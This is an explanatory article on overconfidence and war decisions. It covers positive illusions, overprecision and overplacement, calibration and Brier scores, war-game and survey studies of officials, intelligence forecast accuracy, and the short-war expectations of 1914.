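# Positive illusions, hubris and overconfidence in leaders' decisions for war

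## What overconfidence is and how it can be recognised

Overconfidence means rating one's own strength, standing or knowledge more highly than the evidence supports. Political scientists study it as a possible cause of war, because both sides often enter a war expecting to do well, and they cannot both be right. If one government gives itself a 70 per cent chance of winning and its opponent gives itself 60 per cent, the estimates add up to 130 per cent, so anyone who knew everything both governments knew would have to lower at least one of them.

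Even the winner of a war loses lives and money, so two governments that agreed about their relative strength should be able to settle on terms that reflect it. In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), Dominic Johnson attributes their failure to do so to a human tendency to overrate oneself and one's prospects. Theorists who treat war as failed bargaining attribute it instead to each side's uncertainty about the other's strength and resolve. Under that uncertainty, a government may reasonably risk war by demanding more than its opponent turns out to be willing to give. Choosing between these explanations requires distinguishing a biased estimate from a reasonable one that proved wrong.

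### Positive illusions

In *Illusion and Well-Being*, the psychologists Taylor and Brown (1988) described three common biases that they called positive illusions: an unrealistically favourable view of oneself, an exaggerated sense of control over events, and unrealistic optimism about the future, including the risks one faces. They chose "illusion" over "error" because they meant a lasting distortion in one direction, whereas an error may be a brief mistake.

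The evidence for positive illusions came from many small studies. People rated good traits as more true of themselves than of the average person. Students who worked on a group task rated themselves more favourably than observers did. People thought they had more control over a dice roll when they threw the dice themselves than when someone else threw for them. Most people also thought they were less likely than their peers to have a car accident, fall ill or become a victim of crime. A leader with these illusions would overrate the army, expect events to follow the plan, and underestimate the chance of disaster.

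Taylor and Brown also claimed, more controversially, that these illusions are good for people. They argued that most healthy people lack the accurate view of reality that psychologists had long treated as a mark of mental health, and that the illusions are associated with happiness, concern for others and productive work. People who expect to succeed try harder and for longer, and some of them succeed as a result. Mildly depressed people seemed to see themselves more even-handedly.

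Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, reviewed the logic and the studies and concluded that the benefit to mental health "remains unproven". They questioned, among other things, whether the beliefs were illusions at all. Students at elite universities may be right to think themselves better than most people, and people may define a trait such as good judgement by whatever they do well. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, replied that students also rate themselves above others at their own university, and that patients rate themselves above others with the same disease. They also specified that they meant mild distortions, in matters over which people have some control. Their argument therefore does not extend to gross misjudgements of an enemy in war.

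Later research supports a weaker version of the claim that positive illusions are beneficial. Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2019), in *Self-enhancement and psychological adjustment*, combined 299 samples with almost 127,000 people and found that those with inflated self-views had somewhat better personal adjustment, a measure that includes life satisfaction and freedom from depression. Their effect on relations with other people was mixed. However, much of this research uses self-ratings to measure both the illusion and well-being, and someone who gives flattering answers to one set of questions may do the same on the other. In studies that ask acquaintances about a person's well-being, any effect is small at best, according to Replication Index's *How to Build a Monster Model of Well-Being* (2021). Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception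 most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, compared self-ratings with tests of reasoning and vocabulary in 2,823 people. How highly people rated themselves predicted most kinds of adjustment better than how far those ratings exceeded their test results. Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, could not replicate the finding that depressed people are more realistic.

There is stronger evidence that people overrate themselves than that they benefit from doing so. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, pooled the research and found a robust tendency for people to rate themselves above their average peer. The effect was weaker for abilities than for personality traits, so it may also be weaker in forecasts of victory, which are mostly judgements about ability.

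### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Researchers have used the word "overconfidence" for three different things, which Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), set out to separate.

Overestimation is the belief that one's own performance or strength is greater than it is. Early in the Second World War, Britain's Bomber Command relied almost entirely on its crews' reports to judge whether they had hit their targets. In August 1941 an official inquiry found that many of its aircraft were missing them.

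Overplacement means overestimating how one ranks against others. A general staff overplaces its army if it ranks it above a neighbour's army that is as good or better.

Overprecision is being more certain than the evidence allows. Suppose an intelligence chief is 90 per cent sure that an enemy has between 100,000 and 120,000 troops near the border. If the true number falls inside the chief's 90 per cent ranges only half the time, the ranges are too narrow, whether the true numbers tend to be higher or lower. Moore and Healy report that laboratory subjects' 90 per cent ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Leaders may be too certain of their whole reading of a crisis in the same way. DeWees (2018), in *The Psychology of Perceiving Uncertainty*, notes that Saddam Hussein and George W. Bush saw the situation in early 2003 very differently and that each was certain of his own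 view, though they cannot both have had good grounds for certainty.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. A leader can be overprecise and gloomy at once, by being far too sure of defeat. Overestimation and overplacement often run in opposite directions, and Moore and Healy explain why with a simple model. Suppose people expect to score *m* on a quiz and come away with a feeling, *y*, about how they did. The feeling is unreliable, so a sensible person moves only part of the way from *m* towards it. The feeling is a still poorer guide to how other people did, so the estimate for them moves less:

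own score = *m* + *a*(*y* − *m*)

others' score = *m* + *b*(*y* − *m*), where 0 < *b* < *a* < 1

In an example with *m* = 5, *a* = 3/4 and *b* = 1/2, everyone scores 9 on an easy quiz. The typical person guesses 8 for themselves and 7 for others, so people underestimate their own scores but think they did better than others. On a hard quiz, everyone scores 1. The typical person guesses 2 for themselves and 3 for others, so people overestimate their own scores but think they did worse than others.

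War is a hard task, so if the same pattern held there, leaders would expect too much of their own forces but rate them below the enemy's, which ought to make them cautious. The comparison is loose, because the model describes people who have just finished a task and a leader deciding on war has not begun it. Still, proof that a government expected to advance too fast does not show that it thought its army was better than the enemy's. The large research literature cannot supply that evidence either. By Moore and Healy's count, about 64 per cent of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31 per cent overprecision and only 5 per cent overplacement, although they found more work on overplacement under the name "better-than-average".

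### How most people can rationally rate themselves above average

The usual evidence for overplacement is that most people call themselves better than average. In a much-quoted study of driving, 77 per cent of Swedish subjects thought themselves safer than the median driver. Taylor and Brown treated such results as illusions because most people cannot be better than the average person. However, the economists Benoît and Dubra (2011) showed in *Apparent Overconfidence* that most people can have good reason to think they are above the median, even though most cannot be, so such results do not by themselves show an illusion.

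Their earlier working paper, *Overconfidence?* (2007), gives an example in which a third of drivers have high skill, a third medium and a third low. Their chances of causing an accident in a given period are 0, 2/5 and 4/5. Nobody knows their own skill at the start. Everyone drives for one period, then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

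| Skill | Chance of an accident | Belief before driving | Belief after no accident | Belief after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 0 |
| Medium | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Low | 4/5 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/3 |

Three-fifths of drivers have no accident. Each of them now sees a 5/9 chance of belonging to the top third in skill, and a 2/9 chance of causing an accident, compared with 2/5 for the population. So 3/5 of drivers rate themselves above average without making any mistake in their reasoning. Beliefs across the population still average out correctly: 3/5 of drivers put the chance that they are highly skilled at 5/9 and the rest put it at zero, which gives an average of 1/3.

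An army that won its last war, like a driver who has never had an accident, has some reason to think itself above average. Two armies that beat different opponents can therefore both reasonably think so. But once each learns of the other's record, it should become less confident, and a government that ignores that record cannot justify its confidence this way. Reasonable opponents can both remain optimistic only if each knows something the other does not.

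Benoît and Dubra argued only that this kind of survey cannot establish overconfidence, not that people are free of it. Benoît, Dubra and Moore used a stricter test in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (2013). In two experiments with easy quizzes, they found more overplacement than rational people who understood the quizzes could have shown.

### Calibration and the Brier score

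Overprecision is easier to test, given enough forecasts, by checking calibration, which is the match between the probabilities people state and how often the stated things turn out true. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 per cent and then loses. That one loss doesn't show whether the general judged poorly or was unlucky, but with many such forecasts one can check whether generals who say 70 per cent win about 70 per cent of the time.

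The Brier score puts the accuracy of a set of forecasts into one number:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

*N* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is the probability given in forecast *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

Suppose a general fights ten battles and wins seven. If the general had given a 70 per cent chance of victory before each one, the Brier score, on which lower is better, would be 0.21. That is slightly better than the 0.25 for saying 50 per cent every time. Saying 90 per cent every time would also score 0.25, so the excess certainty would cancel the benefit of knowing that this army usually wins. Saying 100 per cent every time would score 0.30. The score also depends on how well the general can tell the battles apart, which calibration alone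 does not measure. A general who says 70 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which battles will be won, while one who correctly predicted every result with certainty would score 0.

Almost no head of government leaves a record that allows this calculation. Friedman notes that major national security events are rare, officials seldom put numbers on their judgements, and the most important judgements are often secret. Researchers can measure calibration by giving officials long lists of questions, but they need another method for a single decision to go to war.

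### Three questions for a historical case

A bad outcome alone does not prove that a leader's forecast was biased. A leader who correctly put the chance of victory at 70 per cent would still lose three times in ten. Another might have thought the chance was only 30 per cent and fought anyway, because peace on the terms available looked worse. That leader may have been reckless or desperate, but was not overconfident about winning. Even a factual mistake can be a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, as Friedman notes. Success also depends partly on how it is defined, since a government can take an enemy's capital without achieving anything it wanted the capital for. Likewise, a leader who won may still have been far too sure of victory.

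An outcome tells more against a forecast the more extreme the forecast was. Someone who says 99 per cent and loses has either met with a one-in-a-hundred misfortune or was too certain to begin with, and the second is usually the better bet. Hence the need to know what the leader believed, and how firmly, as well as what others made of the same facts. Three questions cover this:

1. What did the leaders privately expect before the war?
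2. What did their own advisers, and informed outsiders, expect?
3. What happened?

Studying leaders' private expectations requires private sources, because governments may sound confident in public to rally their own people and frighten the enemy. In *Are You Certain?*, the political scientist Robert Schub used a dictionary of terms to score how uncertain officials sounded in about 850 declassified American texts, mostly memoranda and transcripts of meetings. The texts covered 44 occasions, from Eisenhower's presidency to Ford's, on which the United States could have used force. State Department officials sounded less certain than others in the same crisis. Where that department had little part in the discussion, or the president had no combat experience, greater certainty was associated with a greater chance of conflict. Word counts are only a crude measure of the probabilities officials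 had in mind, but the texts record what officials told one another before they knew the result.

Comparing a leader's forecast with those of advisers and outsiders can help show whether the leader was overconfident. Advisers usually see much of the same intelligence as the leader, while outsiders see less of it but have less at stake in the decision. If most of them expected a longer or harder war, a lack of information is a weak explanation for the leader's optimism. The leader may never have heard the warnings or may have dismissed them. Writers have proposed causes for both, including groupthink (a close-knit group's wish for agreement) and hubris syndrome (a supposed change of personality brought on by power). If nearly everyone shared the leader's view, the forecast may have been reasonable or a whole profession may have made the same error, and it is hard to tell which from that case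 alone. After any failed war, someone can produce a memorandum that predicted the failure, so the balance of opinion at the time is better evidence than any single warning.

The next step is to compare the result with the leader's specific expectations about how long the fighting would last, what it would cost, whether the enemy's government would fall, and what would follow, since a leader can be right about the battle but badly wrong about the occupation. The case for bias is strongest when the leader was privately sure, well-placed people disagreed at the time, and the war went worse than the leader had thought possible. If the leader expressed many doubts in private, defeat suggests a gamble rather than bias.

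## Overconfidence measured in war-game players and security officials

Heads of government rarely leave enough forecasts to score, so researchers have measured overconfidence in people they can question in large numbers. In 2006 Dominic Johnson and colleagues published an experiment in which volunteers played the leaders of rival countries. It measured how highly people rank themselves before a conflict and whether those who rank themselves highest are more willing to attack. In 2025 Friedman published a survey of almost 1,900 military officers and civilian officials that measured how often they are right when they feel sure.

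### A war game with 200 players

For *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Johnson's team recruited 200 people and paired them over a computer network. Each player led a fictitious country in a dispute with their opponent's country over newly discovered diamonds. Players could spend money on armed forces or industry, and they could negotiate or attack. The team paid everyone for taking part and gave winners a bonus. Before the game, players predicted their rank among the 200, with 1 as the best. The team had complete records for 186 players.

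If the predictions had been right on average, their mean would have been 100.5, the middle of 200 places, but it was 72. Men placed themselves 56.5th on average and women 93.9th, so most of the overconfidence came from the men.

This is better evidence of overplacement than a survey in which most people call themselves above average. When people reason correctly, as in Benoît and Dubra's example of drivers, their beliefs averaged across the population match the true distribution. The average predicted place should then match the average actual place, provided that players gave the average of the places they thought possible rather than the most likely one. Greater skill cannot explain the men's figure either. The averages imply that about 59 per cent of the players were men, so even if every man had finished above every woman, the men's average place would have been about 59, slightly worse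 than they predicted.

The size of the effect may depend on how hard the game seemed, because overplacement is typical of easy tasks, as in the experiments cited in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025). Someone who has read the rules of a game but not yet faced an opponent may think it easier than it is. A general staff that has studied a neighbour's army for years knows more about its opponent than such a player does.

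The players who expected to do best tended to do slightly worse than the others. They were also somewhat more aggressive. Players who launched unprovoked attacks had predicted they would rank around 60th on average, while those who avoided war had predicted around 75th. The *p*-value was 0.049, which means that if confidence had nothing to do with attacking, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twenty. This is just below the conventional threshold for significance of 0.05, so a few different choices by players could have made the result non-significant.

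The link was also not significant among men or women separately. Men both ranked themselves higher and attacked more often, which can create a link across the whole group even if confidence has no effect on anyone. Suppose that 110 men and 76 women played, that half the men and a quarter of the women attacked, and that attackers of each sex predicted the same average place as other players of that sex. The attackers' average prediction would still be 66th, against 76th for everyone else, because a larger share of the attackers were men. That difference is more than half the gap that Johnson's team observed. But a real effect is harder to detect in smaller groups, so the experiment does not rule one out.

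The game therefore provides good evidence that men entering an unfamiliar contest overrate their standing, but weak evidence that this makes them attack. Even a reliable correlation would not show that overconfidence causes attacks, because the team measured confidence and did not vary it. A competitive person, for example, may both predict a high rank and enjoy attacking. The stakes were also lower than in war, since a player who attacked and lost gave up at most a bonus.

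Johnson's team also measured testosterone as a possible explanation for the sex difference. Men have far more of it than women, so it will be correlated with almost anything on which the sexes differ, but it explained nothing within either sex. *Testosterone and Aggression in a Simulated Crisis Game* (McDermott, Johnson and colleagues, 2007), however, reported a positive relationship between testosterone and aggression. *Finger length ratio (2D : 4D) and sex differences in aggression* (McIntyre, Barrett and colleagues, 2007) reported that players with a more typically male ratio between their index and ring fingers, a rough marker of hormone exposure before birth, were more likely to attack without provocation. Men with high narcissism scores had more than ten times the odds of attacking. But both groups of researchers overlapped with Johnson's, and McIntyre's 176 players seem to have come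 from the same game.

Other studies of testosterone have found no consistent pattern. Neyse, Bosworth and colleagues (2016), in *Overconfidence, Incentives and Digit Ratio*, asked people to predict their results on a reasoning test. Men with the more typically male finger ratio were more overconfident than other men when no money was at stake, and less overconfident when money was at stake. In *Self-confidence, Overconfidence and Prenatal Testosterone Exposure*, men were more overconfident if their finger ratio suggested low exposure to testosterone before birth. A large randomised trial of men, *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (2025), found no effect of a dose of the hormone on any of eight measures, including risk aversion and willingness to compete.

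### Later experiments on confidence and aggression

No independent team appears to have repeated the war game. The nearest follow-up, *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012), came from some of the same researchers. It asked 130 men to handle three written crises as president of the United States: a hijacked airliner, a resurgence of the Taliban in Afghanistan, and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. In each crisis, the men chose whether to make a concession, negotiate or use force, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed.

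Men who chose more aggressive policies were more confident in them. The correlation was small (0.19, *p* = 0.006), but the result was firmer than the one from the war game. However, the correlation largely disappeared within political groups. It was 0.04 among Republicans and 0.05 among Democrats, and was significant only among independents. Republicans were both more aggressive and more confident than Democrats, much as men had been more aggressive and more confident than women in the earlier game. In a statistical model that allowed for how conservative each man was, confidence still predicted aggression. When the model allowed for party instead, which left only 67 men to analyse, the result was no longer significant at the usual level.

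Another limitation, which Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experiment measured confidence rather than overconfidence, because nobody can say whether an imaginary raid on a hijacked aircraft would have worked. A sensible person might also demand better odds before choosing force, because failure would have worse consequences. The attackers would then be more confident than the negotiators without any bias. The researchers doubted this explanation, partly because Republicans were more confident than Democrats in eight of nine comparisons between people who had chosen the same policy. None of those differences was significant, though, and a difference between parties does not show that the attackers in either party were wrong about their chances.

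Experiments on bargaining come closer to showing that confidence causes conflict. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* (2021), pairs of people did a task and then bargained over a sum of money that depended on their relative performance. Some pairs did an easy task, which favours overplacement, and others did a hard one. Bargaining broke down more than three times as often after the easy task. The failures happened when there was little money to divide. When there was a lot, every pair that had done the easy task reached agreement, and most split the money equally.

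*Absolute Versus Relative Success* describes an experiment on 298 students that altered confidence more directly. Pairs bargained over a jointly earned prize after receiving an unreliable signal about which partner had contributed more. Greater confidence helped negotiators do better than their partners but left them with less money overall. These experiments fit the idea that incompatible beliefs about relative strength can prevent a settlement from which both sides would gain. They support that mechanism, but because they involved students dividing small prizes, they don't show how often it operates between governments.

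### How certain security officials are

Friedman studied people much closer to real decisions. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, he surveyed 1,894 officials between 2015 and 2023 at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, and one military college each in Canada and Norway. Officers usually attend such colleges when they reach the rank of colonel. About 73 per cent were serving military personnel, and the rest worked in foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other parts of government. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. In most year groups more than 90 per cent took part, so the results do not depend on a few willing volunteers.

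Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, which produced 63,130 judgements in all. Most statements concerned the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others concerned the future, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials gave an 80 per cent chance of being true were true 55 per cent of the time, those given 90 per cent were true 57 per cent of the time, and those given 95 per cent were true 62 per cent of the time. When officials claimed complete certainty, by answering 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Officials who answered with phrases used by American intelligence agencies, instead of numbers, did no better. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time.

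The Brier score, on which lower is better, shows what this excess certainty costs. If someone states a probability *p* for many claims, of which a share *q* turn out to be true, the average score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

With *p* at 90 per cent and *q* at 57 per cent:

0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9² = 0.354

Someone who had said 60 per cent about the same claims would have scored:

0.57 × 0.4² + 0.43 × 0.6² = 0.246

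An official who knew nothing and answered 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. One who knew only that these claims were slightly more likely to be true than false, and said so, would do a little better, but one who knew the same and claimed to be 90 per cent certain would do much worse.

Across all the questions with numerical answers, the average official scored 0.280, and 68 per cent scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent to everything. Friedman stresses that the officials had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But their certainty cancelled the benefit of that knowledge. He calculates that 96 per cent of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

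Professional experience did not make the officials less overconfident. Friedman found that they were about as overconfident as 775 people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had answered one of the same surveys. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that recruited more than 2,000 people to predict world events, were also overconfident. Events they gave a 95 per cent chance happened about 85 per cent of the time.

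The choice of questions could exaggerate the officials' overconfidence. Quiz writers are tempted to include surprising facts, and people whose instincts are usually sound will do badly on a list of exceptions. The comparison between the survey and the tournament is also rough, because they used different questions. Friedman reports that officials were overconfident on virtually any subset of the survey questions, so a few trick questions are unlikely to explain the result. But officials might be less overconfident on a random sample of the judgements they make at work. They also had less reason to think hard about a survey than about a real decision, and Friedman presents their answers as a measure of their first intuitions.

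He also found that the wording of a question affects people's estimates. In one experiment, half the participants estimated the chances that Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010. The other half estimated the chances that Islamic State had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100 per cent, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110 per cent on average, and they exceeded 100 per cent for 244 questions. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a suggested statement is true than why it is false.

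This could affect military advice. Officials may judge an invasion more likely to succeed when asked for its chances of success than when asked for its chances of failure. The average effect is modest, however. If success and failure were equally likely, officials asked about either one would put it at about 55 per cent instead of 50.

### Whether training makes people better judges

To test a way of reducing overconfidence, Friedman showed 689 randomly chosen officials, before they began, how overconfident earlier groups had been and how much those groups would have gained from being less certain. These officials had a better average Brier score (0.274) than the 643 who were not shown this information (0.291). That is a useful gain from reading that took two minutes on average, but the trained group still scored worse than someone who always answers 50 per cent. Officials took only one survey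 each, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

Nearly all the improvement (91 per cent) came from officials becoming less certain, which helps only people who were too certain to begin with. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts two kinds of question about city populations before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial training course. When analysts had to give a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the right figure, their ranges were too narrow. Before the course, they judged about 80 per cent of true-or-false statements correctly but were less confident in their answers than they should have been.

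After the course, the analysts gave wider ranges and were much better calibrated on the range questions, but they became even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made people less confident in general rather than better at telling when they were likely to be right. Evidently, the same people can be overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another, even when both concern the same subject.

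### Intelligence forecasts that were too cautious

Real intelligence reports can show the opposite bias from Friedman's survey. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts had written for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa and put a numerical probability on each forecast in the internal version of their reports. A typical forecast gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Outside experts later worked out what had happened.

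The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of their forecasts, and their Brier score was 0.074. They were underconfident: on average, their probabilities were about eight percentage points too close to 50 per cent. Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts more extreme, for instance by changing 75 per cent to 90 and 90 to 100, would have removed most of the error. Friedman advises officials to treat a 90 per cent judgement as closer to 60, but that adjustment would have made these forecasts far worse.

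| | *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* | Mandel and Barnes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,894 officials | 15 analysts |
| Judgements | 63,130 | 1,514 |
| Who chose the questions | The researcher | Mostly the analysts and their managers |
| Checking by others | None | Managers, and often other experts |
| Average Brier score | 0.280 | 0.074 |
| Bias | Overconfident | Underconfident |

The analysts' high success rate accounts for part of the difference. Someone who is right most of the time has little room to be overconfident, as an article on the Canadian research in the magazine Policy Options points out. Even if the analysts had claimed complete certainty every time, they would have been wrong in only 6 per cent of cases. The analysts' questions may also have been easier, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts.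 In a larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Barnes examined 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely". They again found good accuracy and underconfidence, and no sign that easy topics were the main reason.

Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are careful because they have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, and that discussion with colleagues also helps. The analysts were most cautious on the questions that mattered most to policymakers, which fits that explanation. The analysts could also leave out what they did not know, whereas Friedman's officials had to answer every question he asked. The main analysis excluded forecasts that had no number or were too vague to check. Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50 per cent guesses raised the Brier score only to 0.097.

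Research on American analysts is less consistent. Kelly and Mandel cite a 1975 study that found a small but consistent tendency towards overconfidence in forecasts of military events. Friedman describes two later studies. In one, Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons in National Intelligence Estimates, the formal assessments of the American intelligence agencies, and found that they were overconfident at first but improved over time. In the other, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. The reports they studied expressed probabilities in words, so readers had to supply the numbers needed for scoring. Mandel objected in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* that these numbers closely followed the readers' own opinions about what would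 happen. The scores may therefore reflect the readers' opinions as much as the content of the reports.

Mandel and Irwin (2021) observe in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most agencies do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, so they could not say which bias their own analysts have. Yet they train analysts to guard against overconfidence and pay almost no attention to underconfidence. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) warn in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that such training may only make reports vaguer and less useful to readers.

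The Canadian results are a limited guide to decisions about war because Mandel and Barnes left out conditional forecasts, or forecasts of what will happen if something else happens first. A government considering an invasion needs such forecasts because it wants to know what will follow if it attacks. Leaders also do not have to submit their own expectations to a manager for review. Friedman argues that they often rely on intuition when time is short, and sometimes when it is not. Discussion may correct their first impressions, but it can also make a group whose members already agree more extreme. A leader may therefore receive cautious intelligence reports and still make a decision with the overconfidence that Friedman measured.

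### From excess certainty to a decision for war

Friedman measured overprecision about world affairs, not whether officials overrate their own country. A few questions came close to that, such as whether Iraqi forces would retake Mosul within six months, but most were about matters like military spending, oil exports and refugees. Officials can be far too sure of their answers to those questions and still have a realistic view of their country's army. Friedman notes that his use of "overconfidence" differs in this way from its use in Johnson's war game.

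The survey covered no officials from China or Russia, and it did not measure what rivals expect of a war with each other. The Japan Times' *Leadership hubris could start a war* (2025), a newspaper column, nevertheless took it as showing that leaders and policy elites in the major military powers could stumble into war through mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to do well. Friedman suggests only that a tendency to accept false statements as true may contribute to mutual optimism, since at least one side must overestimate its chances.

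Excess certainty can still lead to a mistaken war without any inflated view of one's own side. Suppose that victory is worth 100 to a government, defeat is worth −100, fighting costs 40 whatever the result, and peace is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of victory, the expected value of war is:

100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) − 40 = 200*p* − 140

A government that sees a 90 per cent chance of victory calculates the expected value of war as +40, so it attacks. If predictions made with that much confidence come true only 57 per cent of the time, the expected value is really −26, and the government should have stayed at peace.

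With these values, war is worthwhile only if the chance of victory is above 70 per cent. In Friedman's survey, even the statements that officials put at 95 per cent were true only 62 per cent of the time. If forecasts of victory were that unreliable, a government that trusted its officials' figures would fight many wars it should avoid. Excess certainty about low chances would do less harm. Statements that officials put at 10 per cent were true 32 per cent of the time, but both figures are below 70 per cent, so this government would be right not to attack in either case. Because war is destructive, a government needs good odds to justify one, and overprecision makes good odds look better than they are.

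The example's error rate comes from questions that were mostly about facts, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasts of victory. Friedman found that officials were even more overconfident in predictions than in factual judgements, although the predictions may have been harder. The example also leaves out the enemy government, which may give way without a war if it is equally certain that it will lose.

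The value of peace matters as much as the chance of winning. Suppose the government expects peace to bring a slow loss of territory or power, and values it at −50 instead of 0. Better calibration would not stop this government from attacking, because war at a 57 per cent chance of victory is still worth −26, which is now better than peace. War remains the better option until the chance of victory falls below 45 per cent.

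## The expectation of a short war in 1914

In late July 1914 Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, which it blamed for the murder of the heir to its throne. Russia mobilised to support Serbia, and Germany, Austria-Hungary's ally, declared war on Russia and its ally France. Britain entered the war when German troops invaded Belgium. The fighting lasted until November 1918.

For much of the twentieth century, historians believed that leaders on both sides had expected the war to end within months. If they were right, 1914 is a clear case of overconfidence leading to war, and Johnson (2004) uses it as one in *Who dares wins*. Since the 1990s, however, many historians have concluded that leading planners, especially in Germany, feared a war lasting years, and these historians have to explain why the planners were willing to fight it.

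### The short-war illusion and the cult of the offensive

The short-war illusion is the belief, before a war, that the fighting will be decisive within weeks or months. David Morgan-Owen's *Imagined War* (2025), an article in the First World War encyclopedia *1914-1918-online*, traces the history of the idea. In 1958 the American historian Bernadotte Schmitt called the expectation of a brief struggle widespread. Farrar's *The Short-War Illusion* (1973), a study of German policy from August to December 1914, helped to popularise the phrase, and by the 1980s most historians accepted the idea.

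The Franco-Prussian War had made a quick victory look possible. In 1870 the Prussians used railways to gather their armies quickly and captured the French emperor within seven weeks, although the French fought on for almost five more months. Some officials also thought that modern economies were too fragile to survive a long war.

In the older account, Europeans also believed that attack would beat defence. Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that they came to believe this just as machine guns, barbed wire and railways were making defenders stronger. Joseph Joffre, chief of the French general staff, declared in 1912 that his army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". Émile Driant, a member of the French parliament, predicted that the first great battle would decide the whole war. Jack Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) makes a similar case.

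Some of the reasoning was poor. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, argued that faster-firing weapons help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But attackers have to cross open ground, while defenders can shelter in trenches. If the crossing takes ten minutes, and one bullet in 100 hits an attacker but only one in 1,000 hits a defender, the attackers lose about 100 men at one shot a minute. At ten shots a minute, they lose about 900 and the defenders about 150.

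Van Evera argues that faith in the offensive made war more likely. If conquest is easy, expansion is more tempting and neighbours are more frightening. A head start in mobilising and a small shift in the balance of power also matter more, so governments have more reason to strike first or to fight before a rival grows stronger.

Some recent evidence did seem to favour attack. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the Japanese attacked strong positions and won, despite immense losses. German officers took this as support for attacking, as the historian Oliver Stein explains in 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021). But they also recognised that strong defences were a problem, and gave the field army more heavy artillery to deal with them.

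Confidence in attack is also different from expecting a short war. Foch himself wrote that modern wars would absorb all the resources of a nation. British and French commanders kept seeking a breakthrough until 1917, long after they knew the war was not short. Driant's prediction is evidence about how long people expected the war to last, and so is the phrase "brief storm", which Van Evera quotes from the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. Most of the other quotations Van Evera collects show only that soldiers liked to attack.

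### What the war plans required

Germany faced France in the west and Russia in the east. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of its General Staff, set out a solution in a memorandum of December 1905. Helmuth von Moltke, who succeeded him in January 1906, kept the outline but changed important details. Historians call him the younger Moltke, because his uncle of the same name had held the post before Schlieffen. The resulting plan had five steps:

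1. Mobilise, and leave only a small part of the army in the east.
2. Seize the Belgian fortress of Liège in a surprise attack.
3. March the main force through Belgium, around the fortresses on the French frontier.
4. Destroy the French army about forty days after mobilising. Schlieffen expected to do this south-west of Paris.
5. Move the troops east to fight Russia.

According to Stein, planners fixed the destination for every day of the advance, but never worked out the war in the east. Germany's first day of mobilisation was 2 August, so the fortieth, when the offensive should have succeeded, was 10 September. Instead, on 9 September the German armies began to retreat from the Marne, the river east of Paris where the French and British had counter-attacked.

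A quick German victory depended on five things. The Germans had to get through Belgium fast, keep to their timetable in France and trap the French army. The French government then had to give up, and the Russians had to be slow throughout. If each of these had an independent 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all five would be only 33 per cent. Planners could therefore be far too confident in the whole plan even if their confidence in each stage was reasonable.

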